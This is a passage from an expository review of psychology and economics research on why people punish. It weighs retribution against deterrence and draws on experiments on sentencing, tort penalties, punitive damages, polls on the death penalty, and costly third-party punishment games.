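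However, those told to think carefully spent only about four seconds longer on each choice than the others (31.6 seconds against 27.6), so the instruction may have done little to change how they thought. The experiment leaves the model without good support but doesn't refute it. Rehren and Zisman mention other explanations that would fit retributive sentences equally well. People may have quick intuitions about both desert and prevention, of which desert usually prevails, or they may think of prevention first and then reason their way to desert.

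Rehren and Zisman consider an experiment by Aharoni and Fridlund (2012) the best evidence for the model. Participants read about a crime that the researchers had written to minimize the usual benefits of punishment. They recommended a punishment and were then asked to justify it. If they mentioned a benefit such as deterrence, the researchers reminded them that it didn't apply in this case. A majority kept recommending punishment even though they admitted that none of these benefits applied and failed to give any other reason, which psychologists call being dumbfounded. Aharoni and Fridlund concluded that a heuristic shapes punishment more than reasoning does.

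The experiment was exploratory and had only 47 participants. With that sample, a result of 60 per cent would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Some participants were not dumbfounded, and their recommendations may have depended on the benefits they expected. Critics' objections to similar research, in which people condemned harmless breaches of taboos without being able to say why, may also apply here.

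Being dumbfounded is also hard to interpret. People who want wrongdoers to suffer for its own sake must eventually run out of further reasons, but they could still say that the offender deserves it. People who can't say even that may be following a rule whose purpose they have never considered. Or, after hearing several times that a benefit didn't apply, they may have assumed that only a benefit would count as a reason.

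### When prevention does change the punishment

People pay more attention to prevention when a case highlights it. *Is It All About Retribution?* (Twardawski, Tang and Hilbig, 2020) described a burglary in which the thief stole up to 3,000 dollars. One version gave more detail about the break-in, another about the burglar, and a third about the worried neighbourhood. Participants then judged three reactions, which other people had rated as mainly serving retribution, preventing this burglar from reoffending, or discouraging others.

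In an experiment with 366 people, each reaction to a break-in got its highest ratings after the version of the story that matched it. The retributive reaction, for example, averaged 4.45 out of 7 when the story concentrated on the break-in and 3.54 when it concentrated on the burglar. Across all three versions, people preferred the reaction that would stop the burglar from reoffending (4.67) to the retributive one (3.94) and the one that would discourage others (3.73).

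The burglary story favoured prevention because it included mitigating circumstances. Everyone in this experiment also read all three versions, so they may have noticed what the researchers were changing. In an earlier experiment, 291 people each read one version and chose a single reaction. The pattern was similar, but the only clear difference was that more people selected discouraging others as their reaction after reading about the neighbourhood. Still, if the emphasis of one paragraph can change which reaction people prefer, some of the apparent retributivism in other experiments may come from descriptions that focus on the crime.

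Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein found larger effects when they gave people practical information about prevention. They asked 530 people to sentence four repeat offenders. About half were told that each offender would have to take part in a six-month or year-long treatment programme that reduces reoffending. This information cut the average prison time by amounts ranging from 32 per cent for a violent juvenile to 51 per cent for a drunk driver. Even so, people who knew about the treatment wanted more prison time than the treatment required.

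In a smaller study, 68 people first set a sentence and then learned how the offender had turned out. They could keep the sentence or change it, and where treatment had failed they could also leave the date of release to experts:

| Offender and later news | Kept the sentence | Changed the sentence (average change) | Left release to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent juvenile, treatment worked | 15% | 85% (cut by 71%) | – |
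| Corrupt city manager, repaid the money and reformed | 19% | 81% (cut by 44%) | – |
| Addicted thief, treatment worked | 27% | 73% (cut by 92%) | – |
| Thief and burglar, treatment failed | 31% | 27% (raised by 55%) | 42% |
| Drunk driver, treatment failed | 48% | 2% (raised by 16%) | 50% |
| Murderer, found religion and made restitution | 61% | 39% (cut by 42%) | – |

Some of these changes could still reflect desert. A manager who repays a bribe, or a murderer who renounces violence and compensates the family, may seem less blameworthy as well as less dangerous. Asking people to reconsider a sentence right after giving them new information also encourages them to change it. The larger experiment avoided this second problem by having separate groups choose sentences with and without the information about treatment.

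The cases in which treatment failed are the hardest to explain by retribution alone. A programme's failure to cure a burglar doesn't make him deserve more punishment for his past burglaries, yet 69 per cent of participants either lengthened his sentence or let experts decide when to release him. They apparently cared whether he would steal again.

In another version, participants chose between a fairly narrow range of years and a flexible sentence. Among those who had heard about successful treatment or reform, 52 to 64 per cent preferred the flexible sentence for each of the five lesser offenders, but only 20 per cent preferred it for the murderer.

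Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein deliberately left general deterrence out of these studies, so their results don't contradict the low deterrence score in the British experiment. The results fit well with that experiment's much higher score for incapacitation. People want to know whether the offender will do it again, but seem to think very little about the example his punishment will set.

Professional experience may also make people less retributive. In *Comparing sentencing judgments of judges and laypeople*, Watamura, Ioku and colleagues (2022) gave 50 Japanese judges and 200 members of the public a case in which a father had abused his six-year-old son for ten months and killed him. Participants divided 100 points among retribution, incapacitation, general deterrence and rehabilitation as reasons for punishment. The public gave retribution an average of 48 points, and the judges gave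 it 35. The judges also chose shorter sentences, averaging 14.7 years compared with the public's 17.3, although the most common choice in both groups was the maximum of 20 years.

When the same people rated each reason separately from 0 to 5, the difference between judges and the public disappeared. Both deterring the offender and deterring others scored slightly higher than retribution. People tend to approve of every reason on a rating scale, so the way researchers ask may explain some of the apparent gap between what people say and how they punish. When the public had to divide 100 points among the reasons, they gave retribution the most, but gave more than half of their points to the other three reasons combined.

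The comparison can't show that legal experience caused the difference. The judges were volunteers from an internet survey panel, 45 of the 50 were men, and they were on average seven years older than the members of the public. Even if experience did make retribution less important to the judges, they still gave it more points than any other reason.

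## Penalties judged without regard to their consequences

Students who ignore a low detection rate when they choose a sentence may not have worked out how that rate affects deterrence. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov made the problem easier by telling participants what effects a penalty would have.

### Fines with known effects

In *Intuitions about penalties and compensation in the context of tort law* (1993), Baron and Ritov asked students, retired judges, economists and others to set penalties in hypothetical cases of injury, some caused by vaccines or birth control pills. In one case, participants read that a higher penalty would make companies try harder to make safe products. In another, a higher penalty would make the company more likely to stop making the product, leaving less safe products on the market. Someone who punishes to prevent harm should set a lower penalty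 in the second case, or none at all. Most participants set the same penalty in both, and so did a group of judges.

In a related experiment, participants didn't reduce the penalty even though it could do no good. The penalty was secret, and the company was insured against it at no extra cost and was about to go out of business.

These cases are a better test than ones involving a detection rate because they require no arithmetic. Participants still had to notice that the company's reaction was relevant to the fine, and most apparently didn't.

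Participants also set higher penalties when the money went to the victim than when it went to the government. Neither desert nor deterrence explains this, because the company pays either way. Participants presumably treated the penalty partly as a way to help the victim.

*Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 1999) describes a similar study, on hazardous waste, that included judges and legislators. Most participants penalized companies equally whether the penalty would make firms more careful or make them give up a beneficial product. They also preferred to have companies clean up their own waste, even when it threatened nobody, over spending the same amount on far more dangerous waste from a company that no longer existed. That preference seems to reflect the ordinary rule that people should clean up their own mess more than a wish to see anyone suffer.

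### Punitive damages and the probability of detection

Schkade and colleagues then ran two studies of their own on punitive damages, which a civil court can order a defendant to pay on top of compensation to the victim. Some legal economists want juries to set these awards by a formula. Under this formula, a company that pays for only one in ten of the injuries it causes should pay ten times the harm each time, so that on average it bears the full cost. For a harm *H* and a probability of paying *p*, the total should be *H*/*p*. Compensation covers *H*, so the punitive award should be *H*/*p* − *H*.

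The researchers recruited 699 jury-eligible adults in Phoenix and gave each of them three cases. In one, a five-year-old girl permanently damaged her lungs by swallowing allergy pills from a bottle whose cap was falsely labelled childproof. The manufacturer had knowingly ignored the federal rules for such labels. The other cases concerned a botched leg operation and a defective steering system. In each case the victim had already won $200,000 in compensation. Participants also read that companies pay in only 1 in 100, 1 in 10 or 1 in 5 such cases, because victims don't know what caused their injury, don't know that they can sue, or have poor lawyers.

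If 200,000 dollars is the full measure of the harm, the formula gives the awards in the middle column of this table. The right-hand column gives what participants awarded, averaged on a logarithmic scale so that a few enormous awards would not dominate:

| How often companies pay | Punitive award under the formula | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $19,800,000 | $893,769 |
| 1 in 10 | $1,800,000 | $973,268 |
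| 1 in 5 | $800,000 | $1,012,069 |

Under the formula, the award at 1 in 100 should be about 25 times the award at 1 in 5. The participants' average award was 12 per cent lower at 1 in 100 than at 1 in 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The participants almost certainly noticed the figure. It was the only number that changed from case to case, while the companies' profits and the compensation stayed the same, and the instructions named deterrence as one of the two purposes of punitive damages. But they may not have known how to use it. Schkade and colleagues acknowledge that people might care about deterrence without understanding how it depends on detection.

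Their second study addressed this possibility by asking people who did understand. The participants were 84 second- and third-year law students at the University of Chicago, where first-year courses teach the economics of deterrence. In one question, the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority, had many agents in California but few in Utah, and couldn't hire more for Utah. An official proposed higher penalties in Utah to keep deterrence at the right level despite the shortage. Of the 84 students, 63 disagreed with the policy.

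The other question described a construction worker severely injured by his employer's "grotesquely reckless" safety practices. A jury awarded him $50,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages. The judge cancelled the punitive damages because such a victim was virtually certain to seek and receive compensation. The judge was right according to the formula, since *H*/*p* − *H* is zero when *p* is 1, but 71 of the 84 students disagreed with the decision.

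Ignorance is a poor explanation for these answers, because the students knew the theory and each question included the reason for the policy. But they may have objected for reasons that have little to do with retribution. The tax policy treats people in Utah worse than people in California who did the same thing, and Schkade and colleagues acknowledge that students might have accepted a nationwide increase. They also mention that some students may dislike the tax authority.

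The judge's ruling is also an imperfect test, because it rests on a particular view of what deterrence is for. The formula makes a company pay for the harm it does but lets it go on doing harm when precautions would cost more. Suppose that proper precautions would cost 60,000 dollars and that without them one worker will suffer an injury valued at 50,000. An employer who is certain to pay compensation, and nothing more, saves 10,000 dollars by being reckless. A student who wanted to stop employers from risking workers' lives would have a good deterrent reason to keep the punitive award, even though she would be rejecting the economists' idea of optimal deterrence.

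### Seeing two cases side by side

Baron and Ritov (2009) returned to the question in *The Role of Probability of Detection in Judgments of Punishment* with nine experiments, eight online and one a questionnaire for Israeli judges. Participants again paid almost no attention to detection rates when cases with different rates were separated, but a substantial minority took the rates into account when the cases were next to each other. In one experiment, people were more likely to consider the rates when a question drew their attention to deterrent effects.

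Some participants thought it unfair to consider the probability of detection, but more thought it relevant because of the need for deterrence. Baron and Ritov therefore attribute the neglect of probability partly to what they call the isolation effect, in which people concentrate on the immediate matter and don't think much about secondary effects. On this view, many people who ignore detection do so because deterrence hasn't occurred to them, not because they have considered and rejected it.

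The experiments also bear on an idea from the Princeton research, that people think about deterrence when they set a general policy but about desert when they sentence a particular person. Baron and Ritov varied whether they identified the perpetrator and whether they asked about policies or individuals. The effects were inconsistent, so the idea remains possible but has little support.

Five newer experiments in *When does the chance of getting caught matter?* (Kim, 2026) suggest that the type of crime matters. People consistently recommended harsher punishments for property crimes when the offender was less likely to be caught, whether the victim was an identifiable individual, society at large or the participant. The adjustments were smaller than economic models call for. When the crime caused bodily harm, the probability of catching the offender had no effect, and punishments depended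 mainly on the severity of the harm.

This could explain the Phoenix result, since all three cases there involved serious physical injuries. It doesn't explain why the Princeton students ignored the detection rate even for embezzlement, though they had no second case to compare it with.

Kim interprets the results as showing that people consider deterrence but limit how much it can affect a punishment. This limit has at least two possible explanations. People may believe that an assault deserves a certain punishment and that nobody should adjust it for the sake of deterrence. Or a broken pelvis may upset them so much that they pay little attention to anything else.

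### The moral-heuristics account

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who took part in the Phoenix and Chicago studies, has a theory of why people ignore the effects of penalties. Sunstein (2005), in *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics*, argues that people rely on simple moral rules, which usually work well but sometimes lead them into error. Applied to punishment, the argument goes like this:

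1. People who face a hard question often answer an easier one instead, usually without noticing. Asked how likely a plane crash is, they go by how easily they can think of one.
2. It is hard to say what penalty a wrong calls for, but easy to say how outrageous the wrong was. So people follow the rule "Punish in proportion to outrage."
3. The rule works well in ordinary cases. Outrageous acts tend to be harmful, and people who tried to calculate the effects of each penalty might do worse.
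4. People come to treat the rule as a principle in its own right, and so they apply it even where the reason for having it is absent.
5. In those cases, following the rule makes things worse, and almost everyone agrees that consequences count for something.
6. Therefore, people who follow the rule in those cases are making a moral mistake.

Suppose that a million children a year receive a vaccine that causes four deaths, two of them because the manufacturer is careless. The only alternative, an older vaccine, would cause ten deaths a year. People are outraged by the carelessness and want to fine the manufacturer 50 million dollars. If the fine makes the manufacturer fix the problem, it saves two children a year. If the fine makes the manufacturer withdraw the vaccine, families switch to the older one and six more children die each year. The carelessness is equally outrageous in both cases,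 so someone who sets the fine by outrage will impose the same one.

There is good evidence that outrage and the desire to punish go together. In research on personal injury cases that Sunstein (2025) summarizes in *The Outrage Heuristic*, people rated their outrage and how much they wanted to punish on six-point scales, and the first rating closely predicted the second. People also largely agreed in their ratings, so the ratings of one group of six or twelve people predicted those of another. But outrage would also predict punishment if people hold desert as a principle, because they would presumably be most outraged by the acts they think deserve the most punishment.

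The claim that people have detached the rule from its rationale is harder to support. It implies that the rule arose because it prevented harm, whether people first followed it for that reason, their society taught it to them for that reason, or natural selection favored it for that effect. The experiments with fines and damages show that people apply the rule even when doing so prevents no harm, but they don't show how the rule originated.

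### Is it a mistake?

Critics have mostly attacked the inference that a judgment is morally mistaken because it has bad consequences. Sunstein wants to avoid taking sides between moral theories, so he relies on what he calls weak consequentialism, the view that consequences matter, other things being equal. But in the vaccine example other things aren't equal, because the manufacturer also deserves to be fined. A retributivist can agree that the six deaths matter and still believe that a court must impose the deserved fine. To show that she is wrong, Sunstein would need the stronger premise that consequences can outweigh desert, which a committed retributivist rejects.

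She could also turn the argument around and suggest that "Choose the penalty that prevents the most harm" is the heuristic. On this view, the rule usually leads to penalties that people deserve, but goes wrong when it leads to ten years in prison for a petty theft because such thefts are hard to detect. Sunstein accepts that his approach can't settle the large dispute between the two theories. Psychologists can count plane crashes to show that someone has misjudged how many there were, but they have no comparable way to check a moral judgment.

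Casebeer (2005), in *Neurobiology supports virtue theory on the role of heuristics in moral cognition*, agrees with Sunstein that poorly informed heuristics can affect moral judgment, but thinks Sunstein's case needs a stronger background moral theory than weak consequentialism. Weber and Ancker (2005), in *Towards a taxonomy of modes of moral decision-making*, suggest a different improvement, which is to distinguish the ways people make moral decisions when they aren't reflecting on consequences. This distinction is useful here because a juror who takes a shortcut and follows her anger may award the same sum as one who applies a considered principle of desert.

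The objection succeeds as a defence of retributivism, but it is less successful as a defence of the people in the experiments, because some of their judgments are hard to justify even on retributive grounds. When insurance pays the whole fine at no extra cost to the company, the wrongdoer loses nothing, so a retributivist has as much reason to object as anyone else. A retributivist should also be troubled when companies pass fines on to innocent employees by cutting wages or jobs, yet people rarely ask about this when they punish a corporation. What a company deserves also can't depend on whether its fine goes to the victim or to the government.

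Some people may have meant their penalties to condemn the company, which a fine can do even when insurance covers it. But on the whole, people seem to have chosen a sum to match the wrong without considering what would happen to the money.

### Telling a heuristic from a principle

For the study of motives, whether people are making a mistake by their own standards matters more than whether they are making a moral mistake. Researchers can test this by showing people the harm that their penalties would cause. If someone fines a company to prevent harm and then learns that the fine will cause six deaths a year, she should want to lower it. She should also lower it in later cases without a reminder. Someone who thinks the company deserves the fine should keep it and be able to give that reason.

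The 2009 experiments come closest to such a test. A substantial minority of people adjusted their punishments once they could compare the cases, which suggests that their earlier neglect was an oversight. Most did not adjust. Some of them may have objected on principle, while others may still have missed the connection.

Even when participants adjust their answers, the change may not show what they value. When two cases differ only in one number, participants may guess that the researcher expects the number to matter, and a question about deterrence is an even stronger hint. Researchers could test this by giving the people who adjusted an equally good argument for punishing according to desert. If they changed their minds again, their first change would be little evidence of what they value.

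Researchers could also vary the number of lives at stake. In the vaccine example, they could raise the number of deaths the fine would cause each year from six to sixty and then to six hundred, after checking that participants understood what the fine would do. Someone who cares only about prevention should give up the fine at six deaths, while a strict retributivist would never give it up. Many people would probably give it up at some higher number, which would roughly measure how much desert matters to them compared with lives.

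The Chicago students' answers are the best evidence so far that some people knowingly reject penalties based on deterrence. But nobody told the students how much tax evasion in Utah their answer would allow, or asked them to reconsider.

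## Support for the death penalty among people told it does not deter

Researchers have asked supporters of the death penalty whether they would still want it if it did no good, a question nobody asked the Chicago law students. Capital punishment suits this test because most people already have a view on it, and many supporters have said that it deters murder.

### Supposing that it does not deter

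For *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, Ellsworth and Ross (1983) surveyed 500 people in northern California, of whom 58.8 per cent favoured the death penalty and 30.8 per cent opposed it. Most knew little about the facts and said their attitude would stay the same if their beliefs about deterrence turned out to be wrong. They also tended to endorse every reason that fitted their side. Ellsworth and Ross concluded that the attitude doesn't come from reasoned beliefs and may be an emotional expression of how people see themselves ideologically.

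*Hardening of the Attitudes* (Gross and Ellsworth, 1994) reviewed two decades of research and found the same indifference to facts among supporters and opponents of the death penalty. An opponent who would still object to executions if they saved lives presumably thinks that killing prisoners is wrong. So indifference to deterrence does not by itself show that someone wants retribution, since people can support or oppose the death penalty for reasons unrelated to preventing crime.

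It is also unclear how literally to take the answers. Many of the Californians endorsed a mandatory death penalty for the most serious crimes, which would mean executing everyone convicted of them, yet there was no crime for which a majority wanted this. They seem to have used "mandatory" to express the strongest disapproval. Someone who says she would favour the death penalty even if it didn't deter may likewise be expressing how strongly she feels about murder.

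Supporters don't stand firm whatever they are asked to suppose, though. In a Harris poll from December 2003, which Death Penalty Information Center's *Public Opinion* (2025) describes, 69 per cent of Americans supported the death penalty, but only 37 per cent said they would do so if they believed that "quite a substantial number" of innocent people were convicted of murder. That is what one would expect of people who care about desert, because the innocent don't deserve to die. (Someone who cares only about saving lives would also be troubled.)

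But people may be poor at predicting how a fact would affect them. In May 2003, 73 per cent of Americans told the polling company Gallup that an innocent person had been executed, and two weeks later 70 per cent said they favoured the death penalty. At least four in ten must have held both views. Believing that one innocent person has been executed is different from believing that a substantial number have, but the overlap is still a reason to be wary of answers to hypothetical questions, including those about deterrence.

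### Support after belief in deterrence fell

Americans' actual beliefs about deterrence have changed a great deal, which allows a test that doesn't rely on supposition. This table gives the percentages from Gallup polls that asked about support and deterrence at the same time, or within days of each other in 2006:

| Date | Favoured the death penalty | Believed that it deters murder |
|---|---|---|
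| January 1985 | 72 | 62 |
| January 1986 | 70 | 61 |
| June 1991 | 76 | 51 |
| May 2006 | 65 | 34 |
| October 2011 | 61 | 32 |

The share of Americans who believed the death penalty deters fell by 30 percentage points between 1985 and 2011, while the share who favoured it fell by 11. Between 1986 and 1991, the two shares moved in opposite directions. Even if everyone who believed in deterrence in 2011 also favoured the death penalty, 29 per cent of Americans, or almost half of all supporters, favoured it without that belief.

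Earlier polls show a similar pattern. *American Public Opinion on the Death Penalty* (Gross, 1998) reports that belief in deterrence stayed at about 60 per cent from 1972 to 1990, while support for the death penalty rose sharply in the 1970s and early 1980s. People who had been victims of crime, or who feared it, were no more likely than others to favour the death penalty, which is evidence against rising crime as the explanation. When a 1981 poll asked for the best way to reduce crime, only 5 per cent mentioned the death penalty.

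Support has followed moral judgment more closely. The share of Americans who told Gallup that the death penalty was morally acceptable fell from 71 per cent in 2006 to 52 per cent in May 2026. Support fell by a similar amount over those twenty years, to 49 per cent in the poll reported in *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level* (Jones, 2026). It had not been below 50 per cent since 1971. The similar declines are not very surprising, because calling a punishment morally acceptable is close to favouring it.

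Oliphant and Cerda (2026), in *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*, report much higher support, at 66 per cent, in a Pew Research Center survey of 3,554 adults in July 2026. Pew now questions people mostly online, while Gallup uses the telephone. When Pew ran telephone and online surveys at about the same time in 2019 and 2020, support was 9 to 13 points lower by telephone. Perhaps some people are reluctant to tell an interviewer that they favour executions. The timing may also have mattered, since Miller (2026), in *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution*, notes that Gallup's poll followed a failed execution in Tennessee.

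In the Pew survey, 39 per cent said the death penalty deters serious crime and 59 per cent said it does not. Pew Research Center's *Supporters of the death penalty think it is morally justified for crimes like murder* reports that, among supporters alone, 50 per cent said it deters and 90 per cent said it is morally justified for a crime like murder. So about a third of American adults favour the death penalty without believing that it deters. These people are better evidence than the Californians of 1983, because they didn't have to imagine that their beliefs were false. The 90 per cent figure is weaker evidence of a belief in desert than it seems, since a person can think an execution morally justified because it will save lives.

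### The reasons people give

Deterrence was the most common reason people gave for supporting the death penalty in the older surveys that Carlsmith and colleagues reviewed, but by 1991 it no longer was in the United States. Gallup has asked supporters four times to explain their view in their own words. The table shows the percentage who mentioned each of five reasons, and some people gave more than one.

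| Reason | 1991 | 2001 | 2003 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An eye for an eye, or it fits the crime | 50 | 48 | 37 | 35 |
| They deserve it | – | 6 | 13 | 14 |
| It keeps them from repeating the crime | 19 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| It deters others or sets an example | 13 | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| It saves taxpayers money | 13 | 20 | 11 | 14 |

Deterrence had already become a less common reason for support before the first of these polls. In 1981, 35 per cent of the people in a survey by ABC News and the *Washington Post* gave it as a basis for their support, although part of the gap may be because a different pollster asked the question. Since 1991 the share citing deterrence has fallen further, but the share citing desert has not risen. About half of supporters mentioned some form of desert in each poll, counting the first two rows together.

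The change since the early 1980s could mean that supporters' motives changed, or that people became more willing to admit to a motive they had always had. Gross and Ellsworth did find that retribution had become more acceptable to express, but the polls don't show which happened. In either case, most supporters in 1991 still believed that executions deter, but few gave this as their reason. Their support doesn't seem to have depended much on that belief.

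### Whether executions deter

People who are told that execution does not deter may reasonably doubt it, because the research is inconclusive. In 1975 the economist Isaac Ehrlich estimated that each execution in the United States had prevented seven or eight murders. One objection, which Fagan describes in *Death and Deterrence Redux* (2006), is that Ehrlich combined the figures for all the states. If one state executed fewer people while murders rose in another, his method would count that as a sign of deterrence, although nobody in the second state had any less reason to fear execution. By 1978, a panel appointed by the National Academy of Sciences had strongly criticized Ehrlich's study.

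Newer studies with better data reached conflicting results. *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*, a 2012 review by a committee of the National Research Council, concluded that these studies don't show whether capital punishment raises the murder rate, lowers it or has no effect, and that nobody should use them to decide policy. Most of the studies left out the punishment that murderers would otherwise receive, so they couldn't show whether execution deters better than a long prison term. They also relied on implausible assumptions about how potential murderers judge the risk of being executed.

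Criminologists are more sceptical than the public. In a survey that the Death Penalty Information Center summarizes, 94 per cent agreed that there was little empirical evidence for a deterrent effect, and 90 per cent said the death penalty had little effect on murder overall. The second claim goes further than the committee's conclusion. A supporter who still believes that executions deter some murderers is therefore guessing, but isn't contradicting an established finding.

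### How supporters respond to evidence

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published an experiment on how people respond to mixed evidence. Half of the 48 undergraduates they recruited favoured the death penalty and believed that it deters, and the other half opposed it and doubted that it does. Each student read about two made-up studies. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. One study found a deterrent effect and the other found the opposite, and the researchers swapped the two results for some of the students.

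Students on both sides found the study that supported their view more convincing, whichever method it used, and pointed out flaws in the other. After reading both, supporters said they were more in favour of the death penalty than before, and opponents said they were more against it. The researchers asked the students how far their views had moved, which is less reliable than measuring those views before and after. The evidence that students read the studies in a biased way doesn't depend on that measure.

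People who still support the death penalty after reading that executions don't deter are not necessarily motivated by retribution alone. They may not have believed what they read, and their support would then still rest partly on deterrence. It is also puzzling that people defend the belief that executions deter so stubbornly if their support doesn't depend on it. Perhaps deterrence does matter to them, or perhaps they want their side to have all the good arguments.

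Other evidence suggests that deterrence matters to some supporters. In 1972 the US Supreme Court struck down the death penalty laws then in force, and Justice Thurgood Marshall argued that Americans would reject the punishment if they knew the facts about it. He made an exception for people who wanted retribution, which he equated with vengeance (Vidmar and Miller, 1980, *Social Psychological Processes Underlying Attitudes Toward Legal Punishment*). In 1976 Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar tested this argument by giving essays about the death penalty to residents of a town in Massachusetts. As Marshall predicted, support fell among those who read about its practical effects, including the evidence on deterrence, and it fell less among people with strongly retributive views. An essay that presents only one side may also lead readers to give the answer they think the researchers want, but that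 wouldn't easily explain why the retributive readers changed less.

A short argument has much less effect than an essay. In a 1994 poll from the University of California at Berkeley, which Gross describes, some people heard that punishing murderers with "an eye for an eye" serves justice. Others heard that courts impose the death penalty in a way that discriminates against minorities and the poor, and the rest heard both arguments or neither. Support for the death penalty was between 78 and 82 per cent in all four groups. Neither argument mentioned deterrence, so the poll can't show whether deterrence matters, but it suggests that one sentence in a questionnaire is too weak to reveal what an opinion depends on.

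### What else the support could rest on

Some people favour executions without believing that they deter murder, so deterrence is not the only basis of support. The other basis need not be a desire for retribution. Suppose that a woman favours the death penalty because she thinks that it deters and because an executed murderer can't kill again, and that either reason would be enough for her. If she stops believing in deterrence, her support won't change, even though she may never have cared about desert. Vidmar and Miller list other practical reasons for punishing that a question about deterrence doesn't cover, such as keeping up the morale of people who obey the law and stopping victims' families from taking revenge.

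Incapacitation is probably more important than the answers in people's own words suggest. In October 2019, 56 per cent of Americans told Gallup they favoured the death penalty, but when Gallup asked later that month whether death or life imprisonment without parole was the better penalty for murder, 36 per cent chose death. So at least a third of supporters didn't prefer execution to imprisoning the murderer for life without parole. In a 1993 poll reported in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Sentencing for Life*, 44 per cent chose life without parole with restitution, and 41 per cent chose death.

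Bowers, in *Capital Punishment and Contemporary Values*, takes such results to mean that people who say they favour the death penalty want a harsh and meaningful punishment rather than execution itself. Gross is more cautious, because some of the surveys worded the alternatives forcefully and asked about them repeatedly. A preference for life imprisonment can also be retributive, since many people may think a murderer deserves to spend his life in prison. But that preference makes it doubtful that everyone who says "an eye for an eye" means it literally.

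Support may also be a matter of identity. Gross thinks that most Americans say they are for the death penalty much as they would name their political party or their baseball team. The Pew figures partly fit this. Among Republicans, 59 per cent of supporters and 33 per cent of opponents said that the death penalty deters, compared with 38 per cent of supporters and 12 per cent of opponents among Democrats. Republican opponents are thus almost as likely as Democratic supporters to believe in deterrence. People seem to take some of their beliefs about deterrence from their party. But party loyalty can't fully explain support, since 51 per cent of Democrats favour the death penalty and 55 per cent call it morally justified, though only 25 per cent think that it deters.

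## Bystanders who pay to punish in anonymous one-shot games

People can tell a pollster that murderers should die without giving anything up, so economists test how much people want punishment by making them pay for it with real money. They often use one-shot games, in which players never meet again, so nobody can gain from a partner's later behaviour. Victims who punish might be taking revenge, so some of these games also let an unaffected bystander punish. Economists call punishment by the victim second-party punishment and punishment by the bystander third-party punishment.

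### The game

The economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher published the standard version in 2004. Sixty-six students in Zurich played it once each, in anonymous groups of three:

1. Player A gets 100 points, player B gets none, and player C, the bystander, gets 50. A point is worth 0.3 Swiss francs.
2. A gives B between 0 and 50 points, in steps of 10. B has no say.
3. C can spend points to punish A. Each point C spends takes 3 points away from A, and nobody else receives them.

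The instructions referred to "deduction points" and never mentioned punishment. Before learning what A had done, C had to state how many points to spend for each of the six amounts A might give. This procedure, called the strategy method, gives researchers six answers from each bystander instead of one.

At each level of giving below an equal split, about 60 per cent of the 22 bystanders punished A, although a bystander who cared only about money would have kept all 50 points. Bystanders spent less when A gave more. They spent an average of 14 points when A gave nothing, about 2.8 fewer for every 10 points A gave, and almost nothing when A gave half.

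Suppose that A gives 10 points and C spends 11 on punishment, which is about the average for that gift:

| | Player A | Player B | Player C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| After A gives 10 | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| After C spends 11 | 57 | 10 | 39 |

C has paid 3.30 francs to reduce A's earnings by 9.90, and B is no better off. A still has 7 points more than he would have had after an equal split, so stinginess remains profitable when there is only one average bystander. In a related experiment, Fehr and Fischbacher gave the victims the same power to punish, and they punished so heavily that anyone who gave less than half ended up worse off.

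### A taste for enforcing norms

Fehr and Fischbacher took their results as evidence of strong reciprocity, a predisposition to cooperate and to punish people who don't, even at a personal cost the punisher will never recover. They reached this conclusion by ruling out other motives. A hasn't cheated C, so C isn't taking revenge. A and C are strangers who won't meet again, so C can't be trying to get better treatment from A later. The remaining possibility is that C cares whether people follow a norm of fair sharing.

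C might also dislike having less money than A, which economists call inequity aversion. Another of Fehr and Fischbacher's games provides some evidence against this. Players A and B each had 10 points, which they could keep or send to the other player. The researchers tripled any points sent. Both players did better if both sent their points, but each could gain by keeping his own. Of 24 bystanders, 11 punished a player who kept his points when his partner had sent his. Five also punished when both players had kept their points, although each player then had only 25 points and the bystander had 40. A wish for equality can't explain those five, since punishing made the gap wider. But two bystanders punished a player who had sent his points to a partner who kept his own, so some of the punishment may have been a mistake.

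These students all came from one rich city. Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, ran the games with 1,762 adults in 15 populations, including foragers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya and people from Missouri. One player divided a day's wage, and the bystander received half a day's wage. The bystander could pay a tenth of a day's wage to take away three tenths of a day's wage from that player.

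Overall, two-thirds of bystanders paid to punish someone who gave nothing. The share ranged from about 28 per cent among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania to over 90 per cent among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya. Punishment became more common as the division became less equal in every population that played this game. In a second game, recipients could reject an offer so that both players got nothing. Rejections also became more common as offers became less equal in all 15 populations, including a Siberian one that didn't play the first game.

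Henrich and colleagues describe a person's willingness to pay to punish as a measure of their "taste" for punishment. They also found that, even in a game without punishment, people gave more away in populations where bystanders punished smaller departures from equality. This fits their theory that norms of sharing and the willingness to enforce them evolved together, partly through culture. Age, sex, education, income and wealth explained little of the difference between populations. If there is a universal desire to punish unfairness, its strength seems to depend heavily on where a person grows up.

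People who pay to enforce a norm don't necessarily want retribution. C may want A to suffer for being selfish, or may want people to share and hope the penalty will teach A to do so. C's spending can't change what A gives in this game, because A chooses without knowing what C spends. But A finds out about the penalty and might treat other people better afterwards, so ruling out deterrence as a motive requires hiding the punishment from A.

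### How the design could inflate punishment

Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013), in *Do humans really punish altruistically?*, argue that the standard game makes bystanders look more punitive than they are. Punishing is C's only possible action, so anything C does out of confusion or boredom counts as punishment. The strategy method may add to the problem, because a person who answers the same question six times, with only A's generosity changing, may assume that the researchers expect her answers to change too. She must also guess how she would react to selfishness she hasn't yet seen, and people often overestimate how upset they will be. C also knows that the other players will see the result.

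They designed a game without these features for 315 students at the University of Miami. Each player had 5 dollars. In the first round, one player either took 4 dollars from another or took nothing, and the participant was either the possible victim or a witness. In the second round, everyone had a new 5 dollars, and the participant could give some to the first player, do nothing, or pay 25 cents per dollar to take money away from him. Nobody else would see what the participant did. The other players were a computer program, and the researchers excluded participants who suspected this.

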